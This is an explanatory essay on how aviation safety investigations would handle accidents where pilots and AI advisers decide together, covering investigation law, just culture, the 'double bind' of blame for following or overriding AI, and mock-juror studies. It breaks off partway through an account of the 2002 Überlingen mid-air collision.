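# Investigating accidents in which a human and an AI decided together

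## How safety investigations work and what a shared decision changes

Drivers and doctors already work with AI systems that recommend or carry out actions, and pilots and air traffic controllers are beginning to. When an accident follows, investigators may have to explain a decision that neither the person nor the machine made alone. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, argued that investigators would need new protocols for such accidents. No such protocol is in general use. A new one would have to fit within aviation's existing detailed rules for investigating accidents.

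### What a safety investigation is for

A safety investigation is an inquiry into an accident, carried out to prevent future ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide rules for civil aviation. The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes the same principle binding law. It requires each member state to keep a permanent investigation authority that is independent of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews or run air traffic control, and that takes instructions from nobody.

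These authorities must generally investigate every accident and serious incident. An accident is, roughly, an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major structural damage or disappears. A serious incident is one whose circumstances made an accident highly probable.

Under the European Union regulation, causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and naming one does not imply fault. An investigator can therefore write that a captain's decision to continue an approach was a cause of a crash without blaming the captain.

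Prosecutors and courts may examine the same crash separately from the safety investigator. The investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders and has immediate access even to evidence that a court has seized. Witness statements to the investigator and cockpit voice recordings are for safety use only, but a court or another competent authority may release them if it decides that the benefits outweigh the damage to this investigation and later ones. A pilot deciding how frankly to explain why they ignored a machine's advice therefore has reason to consider that their statement could be released.

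### The usual sequence

According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association (IATA) and the pilots' federation (IFALPA), the state where the accident happened notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. Each of them may send a representative with advisers. In the EU, anyone involved who knows of the accident must also report it without delay. This includes the crew and the people who designed, built or maintained the aircraft. It is less clear whether it includes a company that supplied only a trained AI model.

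The next step is to preserve the evidence. Until investigators arrive, nobody may disturb the site except for safety reasons, to help the injured, or with permission from the authorities who control it. The people involved must keep their documents and recordings, and in particular must prevent recordings of conversations and alarms from being overwritten after the flight.

The investigator-in-charge then reconstructs what happened from the wreckage, the recorders, the witnesses, and the operator's and manufacturer's files. If the accident has drawn heightened public attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days. After the analysis, the investigators send a draft report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. If the investigators reject a comment, they should append it to the report.

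The final report has four parts: facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The authority should publish it within twelve months if possible, and otherwise must issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. An investigator can issue a recommendation at any stage of the investigation. Under the European Union regulation, whoever receives a recommendation has 90 days to report what they have done about it, or why they have done nothing.

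Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, treats human error as the starting point of a safety investigation and describes a railway case that shows the no-blame principle in practice. In September 2014, a train in north-west England nearly hit a group of track workers after their lookout failed to warn them. British rail investigators found basic problems in the design of the task and the equipment, and aimed their recommendations at those rather than at the lookout.

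### Just culture

Investigators depend on people telling them what they did, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. Aviation addresses this problem through "just culture". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on the reporting of safety events, defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff or others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but that also does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts".

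In the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the European Union wrote that just culture does not absolve people of their normal responsibilities. Staff who report an event lose their protection if they committed wilful misconduct, or if they seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty of care. National law still governs civil claims by third parties.

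The definition also ties the standard to training, which causes problems when an AI advises the pilot. Kirwan asked what formal training in machine learning a pilot or controller should have. Until that question has an answer, it is hard to say which decisions about an AI's advice are commensurate with a pilot's training.

### What counts as a human-AI team

Researchers use the term "human-AI team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on these teams by features such as who leads and how much each member depends on the others. They found five distinct kinds of team, and they doubt that findings about one kind apply to another.

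An investigator can define a human-AI team as a person and an AI system that share a task, where the AI advises, negotiates or acts and the person can accept, change or stop what it does. The person follows the AI by acting on its output or letting it act, and overrides it by rejecting the output or taking control.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a finer division, with six categories. The table gives Kirwan's summary of them, with examples from HAIKU, an EU-funded project building prototype assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports.

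| Category | What the AI does | HAIKU example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports people with machine learning, as some tools already do | A tool that searches an airport's safety data for patterns behind recurring incidents (rated 1A/1B) |
| 1B | Assists the user's thinking, like advanced automation | A cockpit assistant that detects when a lone pilot is startled and directs attention to the instruments that matter |
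| 2A | Completes tasks as the operator demands | A control-tower assistant that takes over repetitive tasks |
| 2B | Works with people, starts and executes tasks on its own initiative, and negotiates | A cockpit assistant that helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes the planned one |
| 3A | Runs the operation while a person oversees it and can intervene | A system that coordinates drones and air taxis over a city |
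| 3B | Runs everything, with no possibility of human intervention | None |

Category 3B falls outside the definition of a team, because nobody is in a position to override anything.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) uses four broader levels, from Level 0 (automation with no link to decisions) to Level 3 (operation with little or no real-time human intervention). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a new issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends its guidance to Level 3.

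Two of Kirwan's remarks about EU law need correcting or at least setting aside. In 2024, before the EU's AI Act entered into force, he described it as mainly about generative AI and artificial general intelligence. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), he wrote that the Act ruled large language models out of safety-critical systems. EASA describes the Act as a risk-based framework that applies across industries and reaches aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law. In November 2025, EASA responded to the Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover ordinary machine-learning assistants, which suggests that the Act is not mainly about generative AI. EASA also listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference, which it probably would not have done if the law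 had already excluded them. Investigators should therefore allow for the possibility that the AI in a future accident is a language model.

### Why the threshold lies at 2B

Kirwan places the critical threshold at 2B, drawing on a debate between EUROCONTROL and the US Federal Aviation Administration. At 2B the person and the AI can each act independently to some extent, so he thinks people may come to regard safety as the machine's job. He also wrote that no AI system in aviation could yet negotiate, change priorities or start tasks on its own initiative, and he repeated this in 2025.

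According to EASA, whose wording Kirwan reproduces, a 2A system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. A 2B system and its user pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks between them as events unfold. An investigator can therefore look up who was supposed to do what with a 2A system, but with a 2B system the assignments may have changed several times in the last ten minutes of the flight.

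The line between 2A and 2B is less firm than it looks. Kirwan rated the diversion assistant 2B in 2024 and 2A/2B in 2025. He also warned that developers will be tempted to classify their products low, because more autonomy is likely to mean more demanding certification. The tower assistant, which by 2025 proposed the order in which aircraft use a runway, is rated only 2A. But it carries out its proposal after a short interval if the controller does nothing, which is already a sort of shared decision. What a system could do on the day of the accident is therefore better evidence of whether the decision was shared than the category on its certificate.

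### Four assumptions under strain

Investigators developed their methods for human crews and conventional machines, and relied on assumptions that may not hold when a human and an AI decide together. The four assumptions below are inferred from the procedure, and no regulator has adopted them as a list.

Investigators assume that they can identify who made a decision. When two pilots decide together, investigators can interview both and listen to the cockpit recording. The HAIKU diversion assistant makes it harder to establish who decided. Finding a suitable airport takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The assistant, as Kirwan describes it, offers up to three in under a minute, and the crew can question the selection before choosing. Suppose they pick the second and the landing goes wrong because the runway is poor. The crew made the final choice, but the software had chosen which airports they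 compared, and a crew with an answer within a minute has little reason to spend another 12 looking for a fourth option. With the tower assistant, the controller may say nothing, and the investigator has to find out whether the controller agreed or was looking at something else.

Investigators also expect to find that a machine either worked or failed. Conventional software does what its programmers specified, so engineers can compare its behaviour with the specification. EASA warns that the written requirements for a system that learns from data may not fully describe its behaviour, which cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. A diversion assistant could rank a bad airport first with every component in working order, perhaps because few of the flights in its training data resembled this one. Conventional software can also meet its specification and still be dangerous,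 but with a learned system investigators may also lack a complete description of the intended behaviour to compare with what the system did.

To learn why a person did something, investigators mostly ask them, though Young points out that memory decays and that each retelling can overwrite it. An analyst can learn why conventional software did something by reading its code, but a neural network's code reveals very little about why it ranked one runway above another. Kirwan concedes that forensic work on the algorithms and data may be inconclusive. Some of the HAIKU prototypes offer explanations on demand, but these are meant to help a controller in the moment and may not match what the system computed.

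The assumption most likely to do harm is that an operator who could have intervened was in control. Kirwan expects developers to argue after an accident that "the human remains in charge", and he calls this disingenuous where the AI was partly in control or heavily influencing the user. Events in a cockpit can develop too fast for the pilot to take over. People who rely on a useful tool may also lose some awareness of the situation and, over time, some of the skill they would need to take over. EASA holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask, before approving a system, whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Investigators can ask the same question after an accident. An off switch adds a further complication, because if the assistant was off during an accident, somebody will ask whether it would have helped. Controllers in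 an early HAIKU study found the tower assistant most useful when they were very busy, which suggests that people would switch it on only when they needed it.

### Where the call for new protocols came from

In a 2024 study, Kirwan examined how AI assistants would affect safety culture, the shared values and habits that keep an organisation attentive to risk, rather than investigation itself. EUROCONTROL measures safety culture with a 48-item questionnaire, which operational staff in more than 30 European states have answered over two decades. Because nobody could yet answer from experience about a 2B assistant, three specialists in safety culture, all of whom also work on human-AI teaming, judged item by item how such an assistant might change the answers. The most experienced made a first assessment, the other two reviewed it independently, and the three then met to settle their differences.

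They rated the likely impact as high on three of the questionnaire's eight dimensions, including just culture and reporting, and as low only on management's commitment to safety. These are three people's judgements about machines that did not exist, and Kirwan calls the results speculative. He planned to follow them with a survey of around 50 pilots and controllers who had worked with the HAIKU prototypes in simulators. The case for new protocols rests on his argument about accountability rather than on the ratings, and especially on the double bind, in which a person risks blame whether they follow the AI or override it.

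"Investigators will undoubtedly need to develop new human-AI investigation protocols", Kirwan wrote, particularly for double-bind cases, and just culture principles should inform them. He also suggested what he calls legal sandboxes, in which lawyers and safety specialists could use simulated cases to try out arguments for protecting honest judgements. The AI could also serve as a "living black box", he wrote, reproducing the events before an accident and even the thinking behind its decisions. This is in tension with his own warning that forensic analysis may not be able to reveal how advanced AI works.

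Kirwan does not say which events should trigger the new procedure, what data an AI system must record or for how long, or how to tell a reasonable override from a reckless one. He also offers no way to weigh the AI's contribution to an accident against the person's. He asks whether investigators will need data scientists to examine the algorithms and inputs behind an AI's suggestion, but does not answer the question.

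## What the double bind is and the evidence that it exists

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan based his argument on two cases that both end in an accident. In one, a pilot ignores an AI's advice and trusts their own judgement. In the other, a pilot follows the advice, which turns out to be unsafe. Kirwan predicted that people would find it easy to blame the pilot rather than the AI in both cases, and said that this could be unfair. He called the situation a double bind, a term from psychology, but he had no data on whether people would judge pilots this way.

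Other researchers have tested similar claims, mostly by asking members of the public to judge imaginary doctors. Their results partly support Kirwan. People blame the human after either choice, but tend to blame them more for overriding an AI than for following it.

### Where the term comes from

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and three colleagues introduced the double bind in 1956, as part of a theory of schizophrenia. Only the conditions they listed for a double bind matter here. A person, whom they called the victim, has a close relationship with at least one other person, who forbids something and threatens punishment. A second demand, often conveyed through tone of voice or gesture, contradicts the first at a more abstract level and also carries a threat. The victim cannot leave. This happens repeatedly until the victim comes to expect it, after which part of the pattern may be enough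 to cause panic or rage.

Bateson's group added that the victim cannot point out the contradiction. They compared the victim to a Zen pupil whose master threatens to hit him with a stick whether he calls the stick real, calls it unreal, or says nothing. The pupil, at least, can escape by taking the stick away from the master.

Visser writes in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* that the original meaning of "double bind" became muted as other fields took up the term. Kirwan uses it more loosely than Bateson did.

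### The diversion event

The accident described here is an invention, loosely modelled on the HAIKU diversion assistant.

Two pilots are flying an airliner whose destination has just closed because of bad weather. Their AI adviser recommends diverting to airport A. The captain's weather radar shows a faint return near A that could be a storm cell, and the adviser's display doesn't show whether it has taken this into account. Airport B is also within reach, but its runway is shorter and wet. The crew has 90 seconds to turn towards one or the other.

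In version one, the crew follows the adviser. Just before touchdown at A, the aircraft meets windshear, a sudden change in the speed or direction of the wind, and hits the runway hard. In version two, the captain overrides the adviser and flies to B, where the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. Several passengers suffer serious injuries in each version, so each counts as an accident.

The two versions are identical until the crew chooses, with the same recommendation, the same radar picture and the same 90 seconds. Nobody in either version knows what would have happened at the other airport.

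After the hard landing at A, people will probably say that the captain could see a storm on the radar but let a computer decide anyway. After the overrun at B, they will probably say that the captain ignored an approved AI adviser that had far more data than any pilot could take in. Kirwan thinks certification would make matters worse for the crew, because once a regulator has declared the AI fit for purpose, suspicion shifts to the human.

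### Which conditions carry over

The lack of an exit carries over almost unchanged. The aircraft has to land somewhere, and the captain cannot decline to choose.

On a generous reading, the contradictory demands carry over too. The airline installs the adviser and expects crews to use it, but also tells captains that they remain in command and answer for the result. This second message is partly an instruction about how to treat the first (use the adviser, but don't depend on it), which resembles Bateson's difference in level. If nobody tells the captain how much weight to give the adviser, critics can cite whichever message suits the outcome.

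Bateson's victim can expect punishment whatever happens, whereas the captain faces it only if something goes wrong. If the storm cell drifts away and the landing at A is uneventful, nobody will ask why the captain followed the machine. But either choice exposes the captain to blame if it turns out badly. The people who might punish the captain are also more scattered than in Bateson's families, and may include a prosecutor, an employer, a manufacturer's lawyers and the press.

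Repetition applies only weakly to pilots, since most never have a serious accident. But they do see how people treat other pilots. Kirwan recalls that after the first Boeing 737 Max crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. People accepted that the design had to change only after the second crash. A pilot who followed that episode might reasonably expect similar treatment.

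Bateson's group also noticed that people under this kind of pressure give careful, literal answers, like a witness in court. Kirwan predicts similar caution from pilots and controllers. A captain who admits to having thought the AI might be right, but preferring to rely on experience, could be harmed by that admission in court. Kirwan therefore expects some staff to report less openly and others to agree with the AI whenever a situation is not clear-cut. In version two of the diversion event, the captain would have a motive to withhold the reasoning that investigators most need.

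Only a fairly narrow part of Bateson's idea remains. A person is in a double bind if they must choose between following the AI and overriding it, and can be blamed for either choice if it ends badly.

### Situations that look similar

A choice can be hard without being a double bind. *Behind Human Error* (1994), a book by David Woods and colleagues about how mistakes arise in medicine, aviation and other risky work, retells an example from the Apollo 13 mission. More than an hour after an explosion aboard the spacecraft, the flight director, Glynn Lunney, had to decide whether to shut a valve on a fuel cell. Shutting it would give up two-thirds of the main craft's power supply, apparently for good. He repeatedly asked his controllers whether they were sure before he agreed. (The explosion had in fact already closed the valve.) The uncertainty would have made this decision hard even if nobody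 was ever going to judge him for it. In the diversion event, the weather also makes the choice hard, but the double bind comes from how people will react afterwards.

Conflicting orders also differ from a double bind, because a rule about whose order prevails can settle them. An airline could order crews always to obey the adviser. That would formally remove the conflict, but a captain who obeyed and flew into a storm visible on the radar would still be asked why they hadn't avoided it.

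Investigators are most likely to miss the distinction between a double bind and responsibility without authority. Woods and colleagues use "double bind" for the second, in which people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they consider necessary. They warned in 1994 that machines that diagnose and plan automatically could undermine the authority of the people on the scene, who would remain accountable. The captain in the diversion event has authority and can fly to B. If the software had locked in the route to A, or if the airline disciplined every pilot who overrode it, the captain would have only formal authority, and restoring real authority would fix the problem. A captain in a double bind already has that authority and risks blame for using it.

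### Earlier accounts of the double bind

Investigators can draw on human-factors research that described the same structure decades before Kirwan did. *Behind Human Error* contains an early form of Kirwan's problem. If a machine expert recommends a diagnosis that differs from your own, how much evidence that the machine is wrong would justify following your own judgment? The book's example is a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when circulation is poor. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80% has to decide whether the patient is in trouble or the reading is false.

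The same book describes a busy weekend at a large hospital. Several emergency operations were waiting, a nurse wanted her case to go first, and surgeons complained that theirs were becoming more urgent. The anaesthetist in charge assigned everyone on her team to an operation, including herself. That left nobody for a major trauma case, which the hospital received once or twice a week. None arrived, all the operations went ahead, and many of the staff considered the day typical. If a trauma patient had arrived, a reviewer could have criticised her for keeping nobody in reserve. If she had kept someone back and a waiting patient had deteriorated, a reviewer could have criticised her for that decision instead. Because people usually review incidents one at a time, they rarely see that the policy they are criticising protects against a different kind of accident.

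In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Sidney Dekker (2003) found a double bind in the use of written procedures, and credited the idea to earlier work by Woods and Shattuck. When the result is bad, others blame people for being inflexible if they stuck to a procedure that no longer fit the situation, and for deviating if they adapted it without full knowledge.

Dekker's main example is the crash of a large airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The pilots smelled burning and then reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, wanted to work through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, and all 229 people on board died. The captain looks rigid in hindsight, but neither pilot knew how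 bad the fire was or whether they could land safely without dumping fuel. If they had abandoned the checklists and crashed while landing overweight, critics would probably have asked why they ignored their training.

Managers often respond to such accidents by demanding stricter compliance. Dekker argues that this can make the bind worse, because people then wait for stronger evidence before they depart from the procedure, and they may not have time to wait. An airline that told crews to follow the AI adviser unless they were certain it was wrong would probably have the same effect. The captain in the diversion event, for example, cannot become certain that the adviser is wrong in 90 seconds.

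Dekker also points out that departures from procedure precede safe outcomes as well as accidents, so finding one before a crash proves little. Likewise, an investigator who learns that the captain overrode the adviser needs to know how often captains do this and land safely.

An AI adviser is worse than a procedure in one respect. Pilots can study a checklist in advance and learn where it fits badly, but the adviser produces its recommendation on the spot, so they have no chance to examine it before they must act.

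### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Woods and Dekker argued from cases, but experiments can vary one feature of a case at a time. The most relevant experiments come from radiology, where doctors already work with AI that flags abnormal scans.

The largest of the radiology studies, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a malpractice case. 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

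| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, the radiologist disagreed, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

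In the brain-bleed story, the radiologist fared almost 17 percentage points worse after disagreeing with a correct AI than after using no AI, a statistically significant difference. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, and the only change was that an AI had detected it in one of them.

Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave the radiologist little protection. In the brain-bleed story, the figure fell from 56.3% to 50%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and in the cancer story it barely moved. If the researchers split the jurors evenly, though, each group in the brain-bleed story had about 130 people, too few to rule out a benefit of as much as 18 percentage points. But the jurors were far more lenient toward a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than toward one who had disagreed with it.

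Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. If half of a system's alarms are false, ignoring one looks less careless. If only one in a hundred of its all-clears is wrong and it still missed the bleed, the bleed may have been hard to see. The researchers thought that hearing about the AI's errors also made jurors more forgiving of human error. Bernstein said more bluntly in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is magic and gets everything right. But the effect was much smaller for the missed cancer, where about 73% of jurors still sided with the patient after learning that half the alarms were false.

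Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected jurors' decisions, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 people acting as jurors the story of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. Of the 142 jurors who read the single-reading version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the double-reading version.

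A second reading therefore reduced verdicts against the radiologist to roughly the level seen when earlier jurors judged a radiologist with no AI. It is unclear why. The jurors may have valued an opinion that the radiologist formed independently, or simply given credit for looking twice. According to the US healthcare journal AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

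### Accepting and rejecting advice

The radiology jurors judged doctors who overrode a correct alarm and doctors who agreed with a mistaken all-clear. None judged a doctor who harmed someone by acting on a false alarm, and that case is closer to version one of the diversion event.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used a more symmetrical design. Each of the 1,356 US adults in the final sample read one version of a story in which a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose to a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A low rating suggests a higher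 risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers asked the physicians to imagine themselves in that role. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. The last row, calculated from the others, shows how much higher people rated accepting than rejecting across both kinds of advice.

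| The AI's advice and the physician's response | US laypeople, 2020 | US laypeople, 2023 | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Advantage of accepting | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

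In 2020, Americans gave the lowest ratings to physicians who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. Physicians who rejected its advice to give an unusual dose did what most of their colleagues would have done, yet they scored lower than physicians who accepted it. Averaged over the four stories, accepting the AI's advice raised ratings by 1.2 points, while giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.7.

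Tacconelli and colleagues regard their results as a successful replication, and the overall pattern is the same. But among Americans, the advantage of accepting the AI's recommendation had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size, and nearly all of it came from cases where the AI recommended the standard dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting about equally reasonable. The wording differed slightly between the studies, so one cannot tell whether attitudes to AI had changed. Anyone who cites the 2021 study as evidence of a heavy penalty for overriding AI should also cite the newer figures.

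Almost all the average ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, so people who knew that the patient had been harmed still considered most of these decisions fairly reasonable. Their judgments were milder than Kirwan predicted, but rating a decision on a scale is also less serious than deciding whether someone breached their duty of care.

### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

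Kirwan also predicted that people would blame the pilot rather than the AI. The studies of doctors cannot test this, because nobody in them could blame the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who assessed loans together with a teammate. The teammate was an AI for some participants and a person for others. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story left it unclear who had caused it.

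People held the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. The gap was largest (65.6 against 51.4) when participants judged a story about serious harm as outsiders. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, even though people usually tend to shift blame onto others. The researchers attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They suggest that people see the AI as confined to the role others gave it, so they assign more responsibility to the human, whom they see as having had a real choice. Writers on automation call a person who absorbs blame in this way a "moral crumple zone".

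Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a seemingly contradictory result. Across three studies, they gave 628 people stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

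The two sets of results are compatible if people need a visible fault before they will blame a machine. Participants in the study by Meier and colleagues could see who had broken a norm, and the machine was plainly acting for itself. Nyilasy and colleagues left the fault ambiguous, and their participants shifted responsibility towards the human. If so, an investigation that cannot establish what the AI did wrong will tend to leave the blame with the crew, even if its report accuses nobody. This explanation needs testing, because neither set of experiments used an aviation accident and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

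### Are the two risks equal?

The experiments suggest that the double bind is real but uneven, whereas Kirwan treated following an AI and overriding it as equivalent cases. In the radiology study, half or more of the jurors found against a radiologist who agreed with a mistaken AI, unless the jurors knew the AI's error rate. Agreeing with the AI therefore did not reliably protect the radiologist from blame, but roughly as many jurors found against a radiologist who had no AI. The AI added blame only when the radiologist disagreed with it.

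This matters for safety because the choice that minimizes blame can be the more dangerous one. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's risk of liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that others find fault once harm has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain-bleed verdicts applied to pilots, so that observers found fault with 50% of captains who followed the adviser into an accident and 72.9% of those who overrode it. Suppose also that the adviser recommends airport A, and the captain puts the chance of an accident at 5% for A and 4% for airport B. Flying to B is safer for the passengers, but the captain's risk of blame is 2.5% at A (5% × 50%) and about 2.9% at B (4% × 72.9%). A captain who wanted only to avoid blame would fly to A, and would override the adviser only if that cut the chance of an accident by more than about 31%.

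Disclosing error rates would not remove this incentive, because it lowered the blame for agreeing and for disagreeing by roughly the same proportion. With the brain-bleed figures, the threshold stays at about 30%. Reading the scan twice looks more promising, since it brought the blame for disagreeing (52.9%) close to the earlier figure for agreeing (50%). The equivalent in a cockpit would be for the captain to form a view before seeing the recommendation, but 90 seconds may not be enough time for that.

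Baird believes that radiologists already feel this pressure. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he said of AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients get unnecessary scans and tests as a result. Kirwan similarly worries that staff will agree with the AI whenever they are in doubt.

The imbalance could run the other way in a different organisation. *Behind Human Error* mentions two US warships. In 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* did not fire on an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy reprimanded the captain. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and the Navy did not punish the captain. Other commanders could conclude that firing by mistake was safer for their careers than failing to fire. An airline whose managers distrusted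 its AI could teach its crews to override it in much the same way. An investigator should therefore find out how the organisation had treated earlier decisions to override or follow the AI before assuming which way the pressure ran.

The penalty for overriding may also be weaker in version two of the diversion event than in radiology. Jurors in the radiology study knew that the AI was right, because the bleed was there. The overrun at B does not show that the adviser was right about A, because the aircraft might have met the windshear there. If people notice this, they may judge the captain less harshly, but they may well assume that A would have been fine.

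### How far this applies to investigators

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who read a short story. They heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. The radiology jurors also judged whether someone failed in a duty, a question that safety investigators are not supposed to ask.

Laypeople are the right people to study for some purposes. A captain deciding how much to tell an investigator will think about jurors, journalists and prosecutors, and these experiments give some idea of what the captain has to fear. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people who imagined working with an AI also held themselves more responsible. A surviving captain may therefore have reasons to keep quiet and also fault their own judgement more than the facts warrant.

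The German physicians provide the closest evidence on whether professional investigators share these tendencies. They were more lenient than the laypeople, rating the physician's decisions about 0.7 points higher than Americans did. But they marked down a colleague who rejected standard advice from the AI by about as much as the Americans did. Expertise seems to have raised their ratings overall without removing that penalty. They were also judging someone from their own profession, they came from only four university hospitals, and few may have had a court expert's forensic experience.

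Investigators have months rather than minutes, and normally more information than the jurors had. They can find out how often the adviser is wrong, and that kind of fact softened the jurors' verdicts. But like the jurors, they start from a bad outcome. Every participant in the medical experiments knew that the patient had been harmed, so the results don't show how much of the blame came from the decision and how much from the outcome. Investigators need to separate the two in the step where they judge the choice itself.

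None of these researchers tested accident investigators, though doing so would not be difficult. One group of investigators could read version one of the diversion event and a second group version two, with the evidence up to the moment of choice worded identically. Each investigator would then draft the findings about the captain's decision. A third group could assess the decision without learning how the flight ended.

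## Three past investigations of shared control

Investigators have examined accidents in which a person and a machine shared control, though they do not seem to have faced a crash like the diversion event. In 2002, two jets collided over Germany after a collision-avoidance device and an air traffic controller gave one of the crews opposite instructions. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking away from the road. In June 2026, a Tesla driver in Texas pressed the accelerator to the floor while the car's driver assistance was on, and the car hit a house and killed a woman inside.

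### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. They collided, and all 71 people on the two planes died. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, led the inquiry, and the details here come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

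Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and predicts whether they will come too close. TCAS first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend that the pilots must carry out themselves. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

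The controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seven seconds later TCAS instructed them to climb.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". The crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend". The crew complies | |
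| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent". The crew complies | |
| 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The descent continues | | |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit, including a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight. When the first advisory sounded, the copilot said that the TCAS instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down", the captain replied, meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" Eight seconds before the collision, he pointed out again that the instruction was to climb, but nobody took up the point.

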